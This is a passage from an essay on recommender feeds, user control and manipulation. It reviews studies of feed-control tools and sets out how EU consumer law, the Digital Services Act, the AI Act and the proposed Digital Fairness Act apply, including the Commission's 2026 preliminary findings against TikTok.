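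To leave room for discoveries like Ellie House's, he suggests that the system ask users questions that reveal how it has classified them. For example, it could tell House that she often watches things popular with a particular group and ask whether she would like more of them.

### Controls that people forget

Most people don't change their settings. In the X experiment, for example, most participants were on the default feed when it began. Brown accepts that many users see little value in today's controls, but he thinks more ambitious ones might do better.

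In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a small test of this with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. The user writes down what she wants to see more of or avoid, such as science facts or video games. As she scrolls, the extension prompts her about videos when it can't confidently determine whether they fit her preferences. It also suggests new preferences, such as keeping gaming clips out of her feed if she watches several and then dislikes one.

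Compass removes unwanted videos before the user reaches them. If the videos she asked for make up less than 6 per cent of her feed over 48 hours, it searches for more, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's system will recommend others. If that doesn't work quickly enough, it inserts suitable videos itself.

Fifteen people took part for ten days, eight with the full system and seven with a version that put the settings on a separate page and showed no prompts in the feed. The eight adjusted their existing preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The seven made one adjustment between them, and one of them forgot that the system existed. Videos that matched what people had asked for made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with the full system and 20.3 per cent without it.

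Barua and colleagues call these results suggestive because the sample was small and came from a university. The better match also came largely from the full system's much more frequent automatic steering, not just from people thinking harder about what they wanted. Participants with the full system felt more in control of their feeds, but they didn't rate their time as significantly better spent. They mostly asked for particular topics and rarely tried to change how compulsively they watched, so Compass might show Ruth better videos without helping her get to bed.

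The seven people with the separate settings page show why platforms shouldn't treat unused controls as consent. Someone who has forgotten a setting hasn't approved of the default. Since there has to be a default, a platform could ask a random sample of users what they would choose after trying the alternatives, and use their answers to set the default for everyone else.

### Wishes that form while the software asks

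People may also leave controls alone because they can't easily say what they want. To help them, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built a language-model interviewer. Users answer questions about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and then qualities such as tone. When one person wanted news about "my community", the interview established that this meant north-east Ohio. The model then uses the resulting description of the feed to select and rank posts from Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds.

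The researchers had 400 people describe a feed in their own words. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description, following instructions that covered the same points. Among those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the new feed and 29 per cent preferred the one from their first description. In the other group, the figures were 33 and 28 per cent, so the instructions alone made little difference. People liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50 per cent in the feeds they had first described.

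These are first impressions from a single session, and participants may have guessed which feed they had put more work into. Some found the interview feed repetitive because they had specified so much that few posts matched.

The interview also seems to have changed what people wanted. Interviewed participants rated even the feeds from their first descriptions lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made them more exacting. People often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, sometimes copying and pasting them, and the researchers conclude that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them. Compass users likewise tended to write preferences in response to what was in their feeds. A system that follows users' stated wishes may therefore have helped to create them.

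That isn't necessarily a loss of autonomy. The lawyer's wish to paint also took shape when a colleague asked her a question, but the colleague had nothing to sell. If a platform with diet adverts to show ran the interview, it could suggest "getting in shape" as a topic on an evening when Ruth felt bad about her body. Popowski and colleagues recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting people revise their answers. An auditor could also interview people twice, a week apart, with different suggestions. If people's answers depend mostly on the suggestions, they are poor evidence of what those people endorse.

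### When the explanation is not the real reason

Explanations can influence people too. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a mock online shop that gave reasons for and against the smartphones it recommended. The software took these reasons from a database of facts linking users to products. The reasons against a phone were usually advantages of a rival phone, such as a longer-lasting battery.

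Thirty-one undergraduates first chose a phone after seeing a reason in favour of each recommendation. When they chose again after seeing both a reason for and a reason against each one, 45 per cent changed their choice. Most participants said the two-sided version made them more inclined to follow the recommendations. One explained that such recommendations seemed fairer and so could influence them more.

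The study had no control group and showed everyone the two versions in the same order, so some people may have changed their minds just because they were asked twice. Still, frankness plausibly helps sell products. That is acceptable if the reasons are good, since a student who switches phones because of the battery is responding to a reason. A shop would be at fault if it always mentioned a trivial drawback in order to seem honest.

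Another problem is that the software generated its reasons without using information about how the recommender had chosen the phones. Participants disagreed about whether the two-sided version helped them understand why the shop had recommended those phones. An explanation of this kind could describe Farah plausibly but have nothing to do with why she saw a post.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends items based on a short written profile of the user. Language models produce the profile by describing the films, clothes or songs she has chosen and summarising those descriptions. She can read the profile to see the assumptions about her that explain the recommendations, and she can change the text.

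To test this, Öncel and colleagues had a language model add or remove one feature at a time, such as a film genre, and checked the top 20 recommendations. Removing a genre made it less common and adding one usually made it more common, though the effect varied a lot between genres. The systems predicted people's choices less accurately than the ordinary recommenders they were built on, scoring between 3 and 32 per cent worse on a standard measure of ranking quality, though a stronger language model narrowed the gap.

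Stating in a user's profile that they dislike a genre reliably reduced recommendations of that genre only when the system had been trained on profiles that included dislikes. With the standard version, a user could write "I dislike horror", reasonably expect this to work, and still get horror films. Designers therefore need to test what a control does, as well as whether people like having it. No real users edited their profiles in this study, so it is also unclear whether many would bother.

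### Choosing to be bound

Some people want controls they can't easily undo. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Overall, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

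Ruth might use a feed in the same way. One afternoon, she could set it to keep autoplay off from eleven at night until morning, even if she changed her mind. At midnight she would be unable to turn on something she wanted, but only because of the setting she had chosen. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would probably be grateful for such a device.

Ruth could even ask the feed to move tempting videos out of sight without telling her each time. This resembles the case of Irving, who manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, except that Tonya never asked for his help. Ruth, like the theatregoers, has agreed to the influence in advance, so it seems to respect her autonomy even though she doesn't notice it.

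The arrangement needs safeguards. Ruth should make the choice when she isn't tired or upset, and she should be able to cancel it after a delay. A permanent lock would be worse, because her plan may turn out to be too strict, or she may want a distraction while her mother is in hospital. The platform also shouldn't infer from her clicks that she would like to be restrained, since it would then be guessing again at what she endorses.

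Even complete user control wouldn't guarantee feeds that are good for other people. Popowski and colleagues worry that users might shut out all news or live entirely among people who share their false beliefs. They suggest that the software could recommend more "nutritious" options, which would be another nudge. If Ruth thinks it over and asks for a feed full of political insults, a platform that demotes them anyway can't claim to respect her autonomy. Demoting them may still be right, but the platform should admit that it is overriding her wishes for the sake of the people the insults target.

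## How European law defines distorted decisions

European Union law limits how platforms may influence people. Under several laws, the test is whether a business has "materially distorted" people's behaviour or decisions, a phrase that comes from consumer law. The main prohibitions do not refer to autonomy.

### Distortion in consumer law

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a commercial practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, roughly the care and honesty people can expect of a trader. It must also materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or be likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a "transactional decision" she wouldn't have made otherwise.

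An authority doesn't have to prove that the trader intended to distort a decision or hid anything. It doesn't need an actual victim, because a likely effect is enough. Harm isn't a separate condition, so a woman who buys running shoes because the shop lied about a discount has made a distorted decision even if she loves the shoes.

The directive describes two main kinds of unfair practice, misleading and aggressive, which roughly match the philosophers' trickery and pressure. Misleading practices include true statements presented in a way that deceives people, and omissions of information they need. Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. A platform that lets people search for products from different sellers must also disclose the main parameters that determine the ranking, and sellers may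 not secretly pay for a higher place.

In the invented experiment on the diet advert, about 400 of the 600 purchases on low evenings would not have happened on ordinary ones. An authority would still have to show that the timing impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. It would also have to consider the average consumer, whom the law assumes to be reasonably well informed and observant. Under the directive's preamble, the average consumer test is not a statistical one, so a court could accept the figures and still decide that such a person would have ignored the advert, as 94 per cent of people in the experiment did.

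The directive's definition fits deception better than weakness of will, which makes it hard to apply to autoplay. Lawyers now read "transactional decision" as including a decision to keep using a service, so Ruth's decision to watch four more videos may count. But she knows what the countdown does, so it is hard to say that her decision was uninformed.

### Interfaces, rankings and systemic risks

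The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 goes further in some ways. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The decision doesn't have to be economic, and nobody has to show that it changed. The preamble covers interfaces that distort choices on purpose or in effect, so intent isn't necessary. Autoplay seems to affect whether a decision is "free" more than whether it is "informed".

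EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that Article 25 of the Digital Services Act excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or by data protection law. If watching another video is a transactional decision, a platform could argue that autoplay belongs under the directive, where the test is harder to meet.

It is also unclear whether Article 25 applies to ranking. Its examples concern how a platform asks for choices, such as by making one button more prominent or repeating a request after the user has refused. A platform could argue that the order of posts falls under Article 27 instead. Critics could reply that the DSA defines recommender systems partly by how they order information in an interface, so ordering posts is part of organising that interface.

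Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. It clearly applies to ranking but doesn't forbid any particular ranking. Ruth might learn that her viewing history affects what she sees without learning the exact selection rule, which she would need to correct her confidence in the tram.

Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer for each recommender system at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The option without profiling doesn't have to be chronological or the default.

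Articles 34 and 35 also apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, public debate and people's mental and physical well-being. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they identify.

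Neither of these articles requires intent, secrecy or a changed decision. They resemble Graff's view that a platform can be at fault for negligently putting autonomy at risk, but the harms they list are only partly about autonomy. Alice's months of compulsive scrolling could count as a risk to her well-being, but her giving up French would be hard to fit under any of the listed harms.

### The AI Act's narrower ban

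Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions are met:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
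- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

"Purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, while "effect" suggests that intent isn't needed. In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published non-binding guidelines that help reconcile the two. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if no person intended manipulation, for example because a system learned manipulative techniques during training. The ban could therefore cover a ranker trained on clicks. The guidelines contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. They treat secrecy as a typical sign of manipulation, but only the ban's part on subliminal techniques requires it.

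The harm condition will probably exclude most individual recommendations. Recommending one unnecessary diet plan, for example, is unlikely to cause significant harm, although the Act's preamble allows for harm that accumulates over time.

The ban also refers only to behaviour and decisions, not to what people want. Franklin and colleagues criticised the European Parliament's 2023 draft for this omission, which remains in the final text. They argued that a system could distort someone's preferences now and change her behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to see. They recommended banning the distortion of preferences as well. That would cover a planner that gives people a taste for outrage, but officials would then have to decide which changes in taste count as distortions.

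### How the legal and philosophical tests compare

| Rule | Intent? | Covertness? | Changed decision? | Harm? | Applies to ranking? | Closest philosophical idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | No | Yes, or likely | No | Yes, in commercial practices | Trickery and pressure |
| DSA Article 25 | No | No | No, impairment is enough | No | Unclear | Manipulation as either deception or pressure |
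| DSA Articles 27 and 38 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Disclosure and consent |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | No | No | No | A risk of it | Yes | Graff's autonomy risk view |
| AI Act Article 5(1)(a) | Not by a person, on the guidelines' reading | Only for subliminal techniques | Yes | Yes, significant | Yes, if the ranker is an AI system | Influence that bypasses or perverts reason |

None of these rules makes covertness a general requirement, so the law is closer to Noggle than to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. They also apply whether or not the person endorses the result, although endorsement is central to Frankfurt's and Brown's accounts of autonomy. A court can decide that a false claim distorted a buyer's decision without asking how the buyer now feels about the purchase.

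Under both the directive and the AI Act, whether a decision was distorted depends on what the person would have decided "otherwise". The natural comparison for an advert with a false claim is the same advert without the claim, but a ranking has no such obvious comparison. An authority's choice of comparison feed could therefore determine whether the platform had broken the law.

### What the Commission alleges against TikTok

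The Commission enforces the DSA's rules for very large platforms, and its cases against TikTok are the most direct legal challenge yet to how a feed works. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings against the company in 2026. Those from February and November concern the design of the service and its recommender system, and those from July concern the protection of minors.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission alleges that TikTok didn't adequately assess how these features could harm users. It says that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. It also says that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive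 use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission says TikTok's existing safeguards don't work well because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system.

The second case is about the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed, a feedback loop in which watching one kind of video brings more of the same. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, dated 6 November 2026, says that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

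Officials told Martin (2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*) that they had analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but they think hundreds can harm a vulnerable viewer. They also said refreshing the feed helps only briefly and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The audit by Kaplan and colleagues found that the button greatly reduced cooking videos in an initial test. The two results may be compatible, since they concern different topics and possibly different lengths of time.

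According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the algorithm prioritises viewing time over users' choices to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what people say they want. This would address the problem in the two-minds model, but it could still leave people with one-sided feeds, as ranking by stated wishes did in the Twitter audit.

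In its 2025 risk report, TikTok acknowledged that repeated exposure to permitted videos may harm well-being. Isola (2026) examined the report in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* TikTok rated the general risk from online engagement "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them. As evidence for the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its main safeguard against repetition spaces out videos that do not break the rules. Isola therefore objects that the removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

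That objection seems right. Comparing users who have the safeguard with users who don't would give better evidence, and TikTok may have the data. According to an internal review that Martin describes, the company kept a control group of about 10 per cent of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. But leaving vulnerable people in such a group is ethically troubling if the company already has good reason to think the safeguard protects them.

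### The denials and the possible fine

TikTok rejects both sets of findings. A spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026).

If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker takes this to mean the turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in 2025. On that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

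Both sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides, and there was no sign of a final decision in either case by early December 2026.

### What the findings do not establish

In its November findings, the Commission alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, not that it manipulated anyone. Isola connects these findings to Articles 34 and 35. The February allegations are of the same kind, though Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal blog, noted that the press release didn't name the articles concerned. Even if the Commission confirms everything it alleges, it won't have established manipulation in any of the senses that philosophers discuss.

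To win under Article 25, the Commission would have to show that TikTok's interface manipulated users or impaired their ability to decide freely. Infinite scroll could plausibly support such a case because it is clearly part of the interface. A case about the ranking alone would depend on whether Article 25 applies to ranking. A case under the AI Act would also need evidence that a manipulative technique changed people's decisions and was at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

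Articles 27 and 38 are easier to apply, but they offer less protection. TikTok has to explain the main parameters of the For You feed and offer a version without profiling. Someone who keeps being shown dieting videos could switch to that version, but she would first have to know about it and want to leave her current feed. TikTok could meet both requirements without changing her default feed.

### Gaps in the law

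The diet advert was manipulative on nearly every philosophical account, but lawyers could disagree about whether it was illegal. Some could argue that showing Ruth an accurate advert puts no pressure on her, and that a low mood isn't a grave enough misfortune to make the practice aggressive. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports the opposite view, since it discusses a similar case in which a trader targets a teenager in a vulnerable mood. But the guidance isn't binding, and Ruth, unlike the teenager, is an adult.

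The DSA forbids platforms to show minors adverts based on profiling. It bans such adverts for adults only where the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data on health or sexual orientation. A platform might infer that Ruth feels bad about her body from the posts she lingers on, without using any data that is clearly sensitive in this sense. It would still have to tell her the main parameters it used to choose her for the advert. That may not help her much, since real warnings about targeting have had little effect.

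A feed that selects one-sided stories about the tram referendum is also hard to bring under European law. Voting isn't a transactional decision under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the AI Act requires significant harm. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act might cover the feed if it applies to ranking. Articles 34 and 35 of that Act might cover it if the selection threatens public debate, but only on a very large platform.

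### The risk of overreach

Article 25 forbids manipulation through an interface without defining it or making an exception for good purposes. On Cohen's account, quietly demoting insults may be manipulative without being wrong, but a platform couldn't use that distinction as a defence. Article 35 might encourage the platform to demote them to protect public debate. The sensible way to avoid this conflict is to interpret "manipulate" narrowly and require the platform to disclose what it does, as Article 27 already requires for the main parameters of recommender systems.

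The TikTok case raises a related worry about paternalism. If lawful videos cause the harm, officials have to judge how many are too many, and the answer will differ between a cook and someone recovering from an eating disorder. Officials stressed that they don't want TikTok to remove the videos. Their preference for following users' stated wishes also reduces the worry, since the cook could ask for more, but some of it remains because the person with the eating disorder could ask for more too.

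The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms can't learn to pass the tests without improving. That concern is reasonable, but the secrecy makes it harder for independent researchers to check whether the tests measure harm or just repetition.

### Sunstein's right and the Digital Fairness Act

Sunstein's proposed right against manipulation would address the wrong more directly than a duty to assess risks, because someone could complain that a company had manipulated her without having to show that her health had suffered. Sunstein would target particular forms of manipulation, starting with clear cases such as tricks that cost people money, because a general ban could be too vague and cover too much ordinary life. This approach would work better for false countdowns and hidden fees than for ranking, where the forbidden practice is harder to describe in advance.

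The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would prohibit any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, whereas Article 25 of the DSA covers only platforms. The Act would also blacklist ten deceptive practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to reverse a decision, so regulators wouldn't have to prove that each one is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes this list in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

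The proposal would also settle some of the doubts about autoplay. It explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks. Services would have to let users turn off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen" to encourage compulsive use, in the words of Stanciuc (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*), so critics wouldn't need to prove what the designers intended. According to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*), this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act would also stop platforms from relying solely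 on engagement to recommend content to children.

Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered but rejected turning such features off by default, partly because this might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. Respondents chose to take part, so we can't infer from this what most users want. But in the small test of Compass, people with a separate settings page rarely used it, which suggests that many would never use the switch. Someone like Ruth might also need a way to lock it in advance. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that a company could use the switch as a defence against charges of manipulation, and wants the text to rule this out.

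The draft does less about adverts timed to people's moods. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as well as age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and a brief low mood may not qualify. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, but the draft's article on such advertising leaves it out.

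The Act isn't law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions on it, and either could ask for changes to the off switch or the rules on advertising. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force and allow fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.
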